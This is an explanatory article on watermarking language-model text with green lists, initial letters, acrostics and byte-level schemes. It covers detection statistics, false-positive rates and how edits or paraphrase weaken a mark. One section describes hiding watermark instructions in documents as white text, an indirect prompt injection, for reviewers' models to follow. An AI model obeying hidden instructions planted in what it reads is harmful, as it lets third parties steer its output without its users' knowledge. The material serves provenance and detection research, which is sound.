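# Watermarking language-model text with word lists and acrostics: how it works and how well it survives editing

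## What a text watermark is and how a detector decides

A text watermark is a pattern put into the text a language model generates so that whoever holds a secret can later test a passage for it. A reader without the secret sees ordinary prose. The pattern can be as simple as more words than usual from a secret list, more words beginning with certain letters, or sentences whose first letters spell a secret string. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) traces hidden marks in text back to 1990s methods that altered characters or spacing, and to later programs that swapped synonyms. Language models made the idea more practical because they choose every word by a procedure that an engineer can adjust.

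### Why there is room for a pattern

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each position, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the result by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

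Often several tokens would work equally well as the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words and "sugary" is not. A random number determines which word is used. A scheme that makes many such choices according to a secret rule leaves a trace in the text without changing its meaning much.

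Other positions offer almost no choice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) points out that the token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama". A scheme that forbade "Obama" there would produce nonsense. Researchers call the amount of choice entropy. Computer code and short factual answers have little entropy, so they carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length. A text that a model has only proofread also carries a weak watermark, because nearly all its words are still the human writer's.

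### Key, embedding and detection

Every watermarking scheme has three parts. The key is the secret that fixes the pattern: a word list, a set of letters, a string of letters, or the seed a random number generator uses to produce them. Embedding pushes the generated text towards the pattern. Detection takes a text and the key and returns a score, which the person running the test compares with a threshold.

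*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) formally describes the embedding step as taking a key and the model's probability distribution over possible answers, forming a new distribution, and drawing the answer from it. Detection requires neither the distribution nor the model, so it takes little compute, and a teacher or conference organiser could in principle run the test without access to the system that produced the text.

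In the most common design, the key splits the vocabulary into a green list, which the model favours, and a red list of everything else. The detector then counts the green tokens. But different models divide the same text into different tokens. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) shows that "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5 and three for TinyLlama, and that detection degrades sharply when the detector uses the wrong model's tokenizer. Lists of whole words or initial letters avoid this problem because anyone can read words and letters directly from the text.

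### Where the mark can enter

Software adds a decoding-time watermark as it picks each token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add a fixed amount, delta, to the score of every green token just before sampling. Other schemes leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key only to supply the random numbers for sampling. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, can work this way. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic announced a version for new Claude models in August 2026. With either method, only someone who controls the model's sampling step can embed the watermark.

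An in-context watermark needs no such control. It consists of an instruction in the text the model reads, for example to use as many words as possible from an attached list. In *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested instructions given openly at the start of a conversation and instructions hidden in a document that a user gives the model. The method depends on the model following the instruction.

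The mark can also be added to a finished text, whoever wrote it. Older programs did this by swapping synonyms, but they could hide only a bit or two of information per sentence, and an editor could easily undo the swaps. Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model paraphrase the text chunk by chunk, applying a decoding-time watermark as the model generates the paraphrase. This suits an author who wants to trace copies of a book, but it doesn't help catch a reviewer who secretly used a chatbot, because the reviewer has no reason to run the extra step.

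### The z-statistic

However the mark got in, the detector faces a question of statistics: does this text contain more green tokens than chance would explain? The null hypothesis is that the text came about without knowledge of the key. Let gamma (γ) be the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If each of n scored tokens has probability γ of being green, an unmarked text should contain about γn green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1 − γ)). For a text with g green tokens the test score is

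z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text should give.

If an unmarked text has 200 scored tokens and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, the expected number of green tokens is 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector finds 75, the excess of 25 gives z ≈ 4.1. On the normal curve, about 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, so they would count this one as marked.

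The z-score depends heavily on the passage's length. With the same proportion of green tokens, a passage a quarter as long would have a z of only about 2, which is weak evidence, and one four times as long would reach about 8. A short text can still have a high z if the watermark is strong. In the example that opens their paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a 36-token text with 28 green tokens where 9 were expected, which gives a z above 7.

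The same formula works for initial letters, except that n counts words and γ is the share of words in ordinary human writing that begin with one of the chosen letters. Liu and colleagues estimated γ from a standard collection of English texts. An acrostic has no such simple count, so its detector measures how closely the sentence initials match the secret string and compares that with the match for randomly resampled initials.

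### What the test assumes about unmarked text

The calculation assumes that each scored token in unwatermarked text is green with probability γ and that the tokens are independent of one another, but real prose violates both assumptions.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, using ten different keys for each. The z-test flagged far more of these unmarked passages than the theory predicted. Much of the excess came from repetition. In the scheme tested, the preceding tokens determine the green list, so a phrase that happens to score green once will score green every time it recurs. One unmarked passage, full of repeated formatting symbols, scored so high that the test put the probability of this happening by chance at 10⁻²¹.

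Their remedy is to count each repeated sequence of tokens only once and to replace the normal curve with the exact binomial distribution. The second change matters even in the simple example above, where the exact chance of 75 or more green tokens out of 200 is about 6 in 100,000, nearly three times the normal curve's figure. The normal curve is even less accurate for short texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that holding false alarms to 0.1% on these texts took a threshold close to 4, compared with 3.09 in theory.

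With both corrections, the measured false alarm rate matched the theory, except when the green list stayed the same throughout the text, where it was still slightly too high. This exception matters for a secret word list, because such a list is fixed. Some words are far more common than others, so the false alarm rate depends on which words are on the list. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose. If it is on the green list, an unmarked text of 200 words will contain it about ten times. If the other 190 words are green a quarter of the time, the total number of green words averages 57.5 and z averages 1.2, when it should average 0. Changing the list at every token evens out this effect. With a fixed list, whoever sets up the scheme can instead measure γ on real text or try several keys on unmarked writing first. The 2025 rephrasing study tested 50 candidate keys for each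 setting and kept the one that performed best.

The false alarm rate also depends on who or what wrote the unmarked text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which concerns a different kind of watermark, set a threshold to flag about 1% of the texts from one unmarked model. The same threshold flagged 4.7% of human-written texts. A false alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the texts used to measure it.

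### False positives, detection rate and AUC

A false positive is an unmarked text that the detector flags. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but the detector then misses more marked texts. Researchers usually report two figures for this trade-off. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of marked texts caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of unmarked ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every marked text scores higher than every unmarked one.

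The two can disagree badly. Suppose a detector scores 100 unmarked and 100 marked texts as follows.

| Score | Unmarked texts | Marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 95 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 to 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 6 | 0 | 10 |

Ninety of the marked texts outscore 95 of the unmarked ones, and the other ten outscore all 100. Marked texts therefore score higher in 9,550 of 10,000 pairings, which gives an AUC of 0.955. Despite this high AUC, the detector catches only ten of the 100 marked texts when the threshold is set above 5, as it must be to flag no more than one unmarked text, so its detection rate at 1% false positives is 10%.

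An experiment by Liu and colleagues in 2025 came close to this. They hid a word-list instruction in papers and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to review them. The AUC was 0.889, but the detection rate at 1% false positives was 5.4%. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content*, warn that even two detectors with an AUC of 0.99 may differ greatly in use. For anyone who means to act on individual results, the detection rate is the figure to look at. Liu and colleagues' detection rates are still somewhat uncertain, because the 1% threshold depends on the five highest-scoring of the 500 human texts used in each evaluation.

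A 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 honestly written texts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI gave this problem of scale as one of its reasons for holding back a text watermark it had already built.

### How a watermark differs from a style classifier

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero estimate whether a machine probably wrote a text from its style, including recurring words and sentence structures, and do not look for a key. Dathathri and colleagues objected in 2024 that such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and could become less reliable as machine prose comes to resemble human prose.

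The first objection now looks weaker. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first among seven detectors, though it treats their output as a measure of style, not proof of authorship.

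So the main difference is probably how the error rate is determined, not accuracy. A classifier's error rate has to be measured on similar texts, while a watermark detector's can largely be calculated, because a writer who does not know the key can favour the green list only by accident, whatever their style. The calculation is right only if its assumptions about unmarked text hold.

A positive result suggests only that a model using this particular key helped produce the text. It doesn't show whether the model wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result is not evidence of a human author, because the text may come from another model or be too short for the watermark to be detected, or revision may have removed the watermark.

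### Measuring quality

A model could pass any of these tests by writing gibberish made of green words, so detection figures should be reported with a measure of text quality. The usual automatic measure is perplexity. To compute it, a reference model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the reference model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Higher values usually mean less natural wording.

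The other common measure is a score from a judge, a second language model prompted to grade the text. Liu and colleagues had Google's gemini-2.0-flash rate relevance, clarity and quality, each from 1 to 5. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses both perplexity and a judge. This is sensible because dull, repetitive prose can have low perplexity as easily as good prose can.

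## Raising the odds of listed words while the model writes

The most widely studied decoding-time watermark is the green-list method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Its hard version forbids red tokens, while its soft version only makes green tokens more likely.

### The hard list

For each new token, the software in the hard version takes four steps:

1. It runs the model on the text so far, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
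2. It puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns the token into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. This number seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
4. The software draws the next token from the green half only.

The private form of the scheme hashes a secret key together with the previous token, so outsiders cannot reproduce the split. The detector uses the key and the previous token to rebuild the split at each position, then counts how many tokens are green.

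About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green, while the hard version makes every token green. Sixteen green tokens in a row are enough for a z-score of 4, and chance would produce such a run only once in about 65,000 tries, so a single long sentence can be enough to detect the watermark.

The ban also covers tokens such as "Obama" after "Barack". The split after "Barack" depends only on that word and the key, so under about half of all keys the model could never write the full name.

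### The soft list

In the soft version the green list can hold any share gamma of the vocabulary, and the software can still draw red tokens. Because softmax raises e to the power of each score, adding delta to the green scores multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ. If the green tokens together had probability p before, their probability afterwards is

q = e^δ p / (1 + (e^δ − 1)p).

A delta (δ) of 3 multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ, or about 20. If many words would fit and the green ones share a probability of 0.20, their weight rises to about 4.0 while the red tokens keep 0.80, so the green probability becomes 4.0 / 4.8, or about 0.83. If one red token holds 0.99 and the green tokens share the remaining 0.01, the green weight rises to about 0.20, so the green probability becomes only 0.20 / 1.19, or about 0.17.

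| Green probability before | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The detector works as before, with the z-test adjusted for gamma. Because a marked text no longer has only green tokens, the detector needs more text than with the hard list. How much more depends on how predictable the text is.

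### Why predictable text carries little signal

When the model is almost certain of the next token, the bias adds few green tokens, and those it does add are often mistakes. The watermark is therefore weak in factual statements and computer code, and an accurate quotation leaves the model no choice of tokens.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that the soft rule almost ignores the list when one word is clearly best, but the model has to be very certain of that word for this to hold. If a red token had a probability of 0.99, a delta of 3 makes the model pick a different token about one time in six. At a probability of 0.9999, this happens about one time in 500. With a delta of 5, the model would pick a different token more than half the time in the 0.99 case.

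Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a quantity called spike entropy to measure how much room a text leaves for the watermark to influence token choice. At each position, they sum p / (1 + cp) over all tokens in the vocabulary, where p is the token's probability and c is a constant that depends on gamma and delta. For a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, the sum is about 0.57 when one token has all the probability and close to 1 when thousands of tokens share it equally. They use the average over a text to derive a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens.

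The test used about 500 continuations of news articles, each about 200 tokens long, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small model that Meta released in 2022. Their average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the formula guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens per text. The texts averaged 159.5, while unmarked texts would be expected to average 100. At a spike entropy of 0.57, the guarantee falls to 100, the same as for unmarked text.

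At a threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. It caught all 375 texts whose spike entropy was above the lowest quarter, so every miss came from the most predictable quarter. One miss, which scored −1.1, was a sports article in which the model reproduced a player's published quotation word for word. Another, which scored 2.4, was a hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format. Text that a model has memorised is close to the human original, so a watermark can change little of it.

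### Why more bias costs quality

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* that the bias changes a token's probability by at most a factor of e^δ in either direction. This factor is about 7 when δ is 2. When δ is 5, it is about 148, enough to make an odd word common. Anthropic's example of such a word is "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". Claude's own watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged, so such a word stays as rare as before.

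The damage also depends on the position in the text. It occurs mainly where there is a best word and a few weaker alternatives, because the bias often makes the model choose an alternative that is green. If thousands of tokens are equally likely, it hardly matters which of them are green, and if the model is completely certain, the bias has no effect.

This loss of quality is hard to see in perplexity, the usual automatic measure. Zhao and colleagues raised delta from 1 to 10 with gamma at 0.5. On continuations of Wikipedia articles, average perplexity rose from 18.4 to 19.4 at a delta of 2 and then stayed about level. On answers to questions from Reddit, it fell from 18.6 to 16.1. A delta of 10 practically bans half the vocabulary, so the answers are unlikely to have improved. They more probably became repetitive, which lowers perplexity.

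Human ratings are more informative here, though they cover only a moderate bias. Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts by LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, from 1 to 5. With a delta of 2, the marked texts averaged 3.67 and the unmarked ones 3.66. This suggests that a bias of this size does little harm to ordinary prose. It is weaker evidence about technical writing, where a wrong word matters more and a crowd worker may not spot it.

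### A redrawn list or a fixed one

In the method described so far, the green list changes at every token. Zhao and colleagues simplified this by drawing one green list at the start and using it for every token of every text, a scheme they call Unigram. The list works like a secret word list, but it contains tokens instead of words and is applied during decoding.

To rebuild a redrawn list, the detector needs the key, the hash function and the exact token before each scored token. If someone has changed that preceding token, the detector rebuilds the wrong list. With a fixed list, the detector only has to look up each token, and the order of the tokens does not matter.

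Zhao and colleagues use this difference to prove a limit on how much an edit can weaken the watermark. Under a fixed list, replacing one token removes at most one green token. Under a list redrawn from the previous token, it can remove two, because the replacement may be red and may also turn the next token red. If the list depends on several preceding tokens, one edit can turn that many later tokens red, as well as the replaced token.

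For example, take a text of 200 tokens with a gamma of 0.5 and 160 green tokens, about the average in the OPT-1.3B experiment. To stay above a z of 4 it must keep at least 129 of them. Against a fixed list, an editor who knows the key has to replace 32 tokens to get below the threshold. Against the redrawn list, 16 well-chosen replacements can be enough. (The constants printed in the theorem are too optimistic, because they leave out a factor of √(γ(1 − γ)) that the z-score contains, but the comparison between the two designs does not depend on this.)

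The proof therefore covers the worst case for a given number of edits. Under either design, an editor without the key would waste many changes and so need more of them to remove the watermark. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the proof gives no guarantee against a paraphrase of the whole text, which can change almost every token.

A fixed list is also harder to keep secret, because outsiders can work it out more easily from samples of marked text. Companies have mostly avoided fixed lists. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the schemes Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed take their key from the last few tokens. The paper proposes a compromise, KeyedLex, which changes the list once per sentence.

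### Counting each token once

Repetition can inflate the z-score of a fixed list too. Zhao and colleagues therefore offer an alternative detector that scores each distinct token only once, so ten uses of "the" add at most one green token to the count.

They checked this detector's false alarm rate on 6,200 unmarked texts, including essays by learners of English, and repeated the test with several randomly drawn green lists. The measured rates closely matched the theoretical ones. The drawback is that the detector has fewer tokens to work with. At a 1% false positive rate, it still caught every watermarked text by LLaMA-13B that had not been edited, but it caught only 68% of Wikipedia-style texts that ChatGPT had rewritten, compared with 78% for the ordinary count.

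However, the theory behind this detector averages over all the lists that could have been drawn, while a real scheme uses only one. If that list happens to contain many common words, nearly every text gets a slightly raised score, even when each word is counted only once.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measured how much Unigram's false-positive rate depends on which word list the key produces, using 100 keys and 10,000 unmarked news passages of 200 tokens. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the worst key produced about 17 times that rate. A small trial can miss this variation. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) found a rate of only 0.3% for Unigram at the same nominal 1%, but that was one false alarm in 300 texts, and another list could have given a very different result.

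Even a tiny imbalance can cause many false positives in long texts. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a particular key can shift the green share of unmarked text from 0.5 to, say, 0.505. This raises the average z-score by only 0.14 for 200 tokens but by 1 for 10,000 tokens, at which length a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts would flag about 9%.

### Choosing gamma and delta

A larger delta always strengthens the mark, but gamma, which sets the size of the green list, can weaken it when it is either large or very small. If the green list is large, unmarked text already contains many green tokens, which leaves little room for an excess. The bias may also fail to produce an excess when the list is very small, because it may not raise the probabilities of the few green tokens enough.

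If the model's probabilities are spread evenly, so that the green tokens start with a share of gamma, the formula for q implies that the expected z-score for a given length and delta is highest when γ = 1 / (1 + e^δ). At that gamma, the bias raises the green probability to one half. The best gamma is 0.27 for a delta of 1, 0.12 for a delta of 2 and 0.05 for a delta of 3. The peak is fairly flat. With a delta of 2, a gamma of 0.25 still gives about nine tenths of the highest possible z, and a gamma of 0.5 gives about two thirds.

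Real text is less evenly spread than this, but experiments gave similar results. Of the values Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried, a gamma of 0.1 gave the best trade-off between z-score and perplexity. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia continuations with a delta of 2, detection at a strict threshold of 6 was 100% for a gamma of 0.25, 99.8% for 0.5 and 82% for 0.75. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) adds that the list can be too small. For each delta there is a minimum gamma, below which detection is worse than with other settings that distort the model's probabilities equally. Its experiments on web text, Wikipedia articles and long answers to questions confirmed this.

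Most researchers use a delta of 2 with a gamma of 0.25 or 0.5. The table compares results for unedited texts of about 200 tokens. The 2023 rows are mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date.

| Watermark | Tested by | Model | γ and δ | False positives | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn list | Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023 | OPT-1.3B | 0.5 and 1 | 0.003% in theory | 76.7% |
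| Redrawn list | Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023 | OPT-1.3B | 0.5 and 2 | 0.003% in theory | 98.4% |
| Redrawn list | Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023 | OPT-1.3B | 0.5 and 5 | 0.003% in theory | 99.6% |
| Fixed list (Unigram) | Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | 0.5 and 2 | 1% | 100% |
| Redrawn list | Wang and Li, 2026 | Three models with 1.4 to 3 billion parameters | 0.25 and 2 | 1% | 99.6% |
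| ByteMark | Wang and Li, 2026 | The same three models | 0.25 and 2 | 1% | 99.5% |

On unedited prose of this length, a delta of 2 is enough for nearly complete detection, and raising it to 5 adds very little. A delta of 1 leaves about a quarter of the texts undetected at the strict threshold. Almost all these figures come from small models. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues tried, LLaMA-65B, also gave 100% detection at 1% false positives, though on only 100 texts per dataset. If a current model gives its most likely next word a higher probability, the watermark would change fewer of its word choices, so detection rates may be somewhat lower.

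### From letters to bytes

All the token lists above depend on the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text, and a conference organiser checking a suspicious review usually doesn't know which tokenizer that was. When Wang and Li scored texts from the redrawn-list scheme with the wrong tokenizers, the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.6% to between 1.3% and 1.7%, roughly the rate at which the detector flags unwatermarked text. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 100% to 0.6%.

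Trying several tokenizers helps only if the right one is among them, and each extra attempt adds a chance of a false alarm. With six tokenizers, each tested at a 1% false-alarm rate, the search wrongly flagged about 5.8% of human texts. The tester can correct for this by making each test stricter, but will then miss more marked texts.

Wang and Li's answer, ByteMark (October 2026), puts the pattern in the characters of the text. They explain it with LetterMark, a simplified scheme meant only as an illustration. In LetterMark, a keyed hash of the last few letters selects a green list of letters for the next position. Because the model still writes in tokens, the software scores every candidate token letter by letter, updating the list as it goes. In their example, the token "tea" scores 2/3 because "t" and "a" are green and "e" is not. The software then adds delta to the logits of the top-scoring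 fraction gamma of all tokens.

A verifier with the key can slide the same window along the published text and count green letters without knowing how any model split the text into tokens. LetterMark uses every letter and changes its list at each one, whereas a reader could check an initial-letter watermark by comparing the first letters of words with a single fixed list.

Letters don't cover digits, punctuation or scripts such as Chinese, so ByteMark applies the same idea to bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an English letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four. The keyed function takes each byte and the eight before it and returns a score between 0 and 1. The software averages these scores over the bytes of each candidate token and adds a delta of 2 to the best-scoring quarter of the vocabulary.

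The detector averages the scores over the whole text, counting each combination of a byte and its context once. Unmarked text should average 0.5. If ū is the average over m distinct combinations, the test score is

z = √(12m) (ū − 0.5),

where the 12 comes from the variance of a random number between 0 and 1, which is 1/12. Small shifts are enough because even a short text has hundreds of bytes. In one set of 50 marked texts, each about 425 bytes long, the median z was 4.8, compared with 0.1 for 50 human texts.

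Wang and Li tested detection on Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OpenLLaMA-3B, which use different tokenizers. Each model generated up to 500 texts of 200 tokens in each of three domains, and a single detector caught 97.8% to 100% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. They set the detection threshold using the same 1,000 human texts per domain on which they reported the false-positive rate. They also checked the theoretical thresholds on English, German and Chinese writing with five keys. For z above 2, the expected false-positive rate is 2.3%, and they measured 1.9% to 2.4%. When they counted repeated combinations instead of counting each one once, the rate on Chinese text was 5.1%.

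Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step slowed OpenLLaMA-3B by less than 3%. The mark also continues when several models write parts of the same document, if they all use ByteMark with the same key.

That condition is also the main obstacle to using it widely. Rival companies would have to adopt one scheme and share one secret, and a leak at any one of them would expose the watermark for all.

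## Instructing a model to favour listed words or initial letters

A conference, a school or a company that rents access to someone else's model usually receives only the finished text. Researchers call such a model a black box because outsiders can send it prompts and read its answers but cannot see or change its token probabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot use any decoding-time scheme, but they can rewrite the finished text to carry a pattern or ask for the pattern in the prompt.

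Outsiders may also have more reason to watermark text this way than the companies that run the models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Position*, attribute the slow spread of watermarks to conflicting incentives, such as disputes over who should control the detector and the competitive risk to a provider that marks its text. They think watermarking through the prompt suits trusted parties such as conference organisers and teachers.

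### Rewriting a finished text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models*, hide the watermark in the choice of synonyms. Starting at the second word, their program hashes each word together with the word before it and uses the result to produce a random bit, 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, the program looks for a synonym whose bit is 1 and swaps it in. It has to go through the text in order because each swap can also change the next word's bit.

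BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words, generates the synonyms. The program partly masks the original word so that BERT's candidates stay close to its meaning, then discards those that change the meaning of the word or the sentence too much. It does not replace pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions or names.

About half the bits in unmarked text should be 1, so the detector can use the usual z-test with a gamma of 0.5. A 300-word text needs about 35 more 1s than expected by chance to reach a z of 4, or roughly one successful swap for every nine words. Yang and colleagues marked the abstract of their own paper this way, and their detector identifies it at a significance level of 99%.

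*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) argues that the method can use only words with several readily available synonyms, that running BERT takes a lot of computation, and that the swaps distort the model's natural choice of words. Its alternative generates several candidate continuations from the model at each step and keeps the one that scores highest under a keyed hash.

*PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) adds new words to the text instead of swapping existing ones. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Its key is a secret table that pairs each word with the embedding of a randomly chosen 250-word document. The words come from the vocabulary of a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, proper nouns and rare words.

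To mark a text, the program computes the text's embedding and finds the table entries most similar to it. Because the pairing is random, some of these words are unrelated to the subject, so a filter keeps the ones whose real meaning is closest to the text. The number of words is 12% of the text's length, or 36 for a 300-word answer. GPT-4o then rewrites the text to include them, about ten at a time.

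The random pairing makes the table hard to reconstruct. It also makes the chosen words better evidence of a watermark, because words picked for being closest in meaning to the text would often appear in it anyway.

The detector computes the embedding of the suspect text, rebuilds the list from the table and measures what share of the listed words appear in the text, counting close synonyms as matches. No formula gives the share that an unmarked text would contain by chance, so Chang and colleagues set the threshold by experiment, for a false-positive rate of 1%.

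The tests covered nine combinations of model and dataset, with 500 texts each. PostMark caught between 96% and 99.7% of unedited texts. Synonym substitution caught between 81% and 99% in eight of the combinations. In the ninth, news articles written by OPT-1.3B, it caught 1.2%, which is about the false alarm rate.

Because both methods work on finished text, the model's certainty about its next token does not limit them directly. The redrawn green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 85.8% of long answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose word choices were highly predictable, while PostMark detected it in 96%. This advantage is not consistent, since the redrawn list detected 99.4% on the same kind of answers by Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose choices were even more predictable.

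### Putting the pattern in the prompt

A conference organiser controls only the file that the reviewer receives, so rewriting does not help. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues designed the in-context watermark for this case. Their paper later appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same main detection figures.

They write the method as

y ← M(Instruction(k, τ) ⊕ Q),

where M is the model, Q is the user's request, k is the key, τ is the type of mark, ⊕ means joining two pieces of text and y is the answer.

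Liu and colleagues call an open instruction a direct text stamp. An operator puts it in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation, and it applies to every answer that follows. A company that builds a tutoring service on a rented model could use one. Liu and colleagues call a hidden instruction indirect prompt injection. An organiser could put one in a paper as white text on a white page. Attackers use the same technique to make models misbehave, but here the honest party hides the instruction.

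The instruction for the word list begins with the list and then sets four requirements for every answer. The first three are clarity, accuracy and relevance. The fourth, labelled the most important, is to use as many listed words as possible without harming the quality of the text. The instruction for initial letters gives the model both the green and the red letters and requires more words that begin with green letters and fewer that begin with red ones.

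An instruction has no numerical setting like delta to control how strongly the model favours the listed words. An engineer who adds 2 to the score of every green token knows how far each probability can move. Given the same instruction, one model may use three listed words and another thirty, so the effect has to be tested on each model. However, an instructed model can in principle plan a sentence around a listed word, whereas a decoding-time bias acts on one token at a time.

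Besides the acrostic, Liu and colleagues tried having models insert an invisible zero-width space after every word, which doesn't restrict vocabulary. Both models they tested did this perfectly in the system-prompt setting, but paraphrasing or printing the text removes the mark.

The prompt doesn't have to contain a countable rule. In *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2024) use one model to write a marking instruction for each request, such as to include rare words or change the style. A second model follows the instruction, and a third, trained on marked and unmarked answers, detects whether a text carries the mark. This adapts the mark to the request but loses the main advantage of a word list, that anyone with the key can count the words and explain the result. Testing is the only way to find the trained detector's error rate, as with a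 style classifier.

### Choosing the words and letters

Liu and colleagues started from 173,000 English words with their frequencies. They kept only verbs, adverbs and adjectives, because these contribute to the style of a text and depend less on its topic than nouns do. They then removed the most common and rarest words, which left 10,857. They randomly chose a fifth of these, 2,171 words, as the green list and put the whole green list in the prompt.

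The vocabulary is cut down mainly because models follow a shorter list better. Dropping the most common words also prevents a listed word such as "the" from raising the scores of unmarked text.

The initial-letter watermark randomly splits the alphabet into 13 green and 13 red letters. The key is therefore much shorter than a word list and fits on one line. Every word counts towards the score, including "the" and "of", so a 300-word answer gives the model 300 chances to favour a green letter.

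The 13 green letters will rarely begin exactly half the words in a text. About one word in six in English text begins with "t", mostly because of "the", "to" and "that", while hardly any begin with "x" or "z". Liu and colleagues therefore added up how often each green letter begins a word in the Canterbury Corpus, a small collection of files for testing compression that includes *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Paradise Lost*.

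If the green letters begin half of all words, an unmarked 300-word text should contain about 150 green words, and a text needs about 170 to pass the theoretical threshold for 1% false positives. Small errors in gamma matter at this length. If the true share in the writing under test is 52% rather than 50%, the average unmarked text scores 0.7 instead of 0, and about 5% of unmarked texts pass the same threshold. Peer reviews and homework could easily differ from Victorian fiction by that much.

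### What the word-list score leaves out

For the word list, Liu and colleagues use the same z-formula with a gamma of 0.2, because a fifth of the 10,857 words are green. But n in their formula counts every word in the text, and most words in any text are not among the 10,857. Nouns, pronouns, articles and the most common verbs can never be green, yet the formula gives each of them a one-in-five chance of being green.

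If 15% of the words in ordinary prose belong to the restricted vocabulary, a 300-word unmarked text contains 45 such words, of which about nine are green. The formula gives an expected count of 60 and a standard deviation of 6.9, so the text scores −7.4. A text with 40 green words, more than four times the normal number, would still score −2.9. To reach a z of 4, a model would have to use 88 green words, nearly three in ten.

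This does not invalidate the detection rates that Liu and colleagues report, because all their texts are 300 words long, and at a fixed length a higher green count always means a higher score. A threshold set from real unmarked texts would just be negative. In the example above it would be about −6, which corresponds to 17 green words.

The error matters when texts differ in length. An unmarked 100-word text with three green words scores −4.25, while a marked 600-word text with 78 green words, more than four times the proportion, scores −4.29. Any threshold low enough to flag the marked text would also flag the unmarked one. A conference that applied the printed formula to reviews of varying length would therefore flag short human reviews before long marked ones.

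There are two simple fixes. One is to measure how often the green words occur among all words in human writing and use that share as gamma, as Liu and colleagues do for initial letters. The other is to keep gamma at 0.2 but include only words from the restricted vocabulary in n. With the second fix, a text with 40 green words and 36 red words from the vocabulary would score 7.1.

Neither repair fixes the errors that uneven word frequencies and repetition usually cause with a fixed list. The printed formula also counts a word only in the exact form listed, so "clarified" isn't counted if the list has only "clarify".

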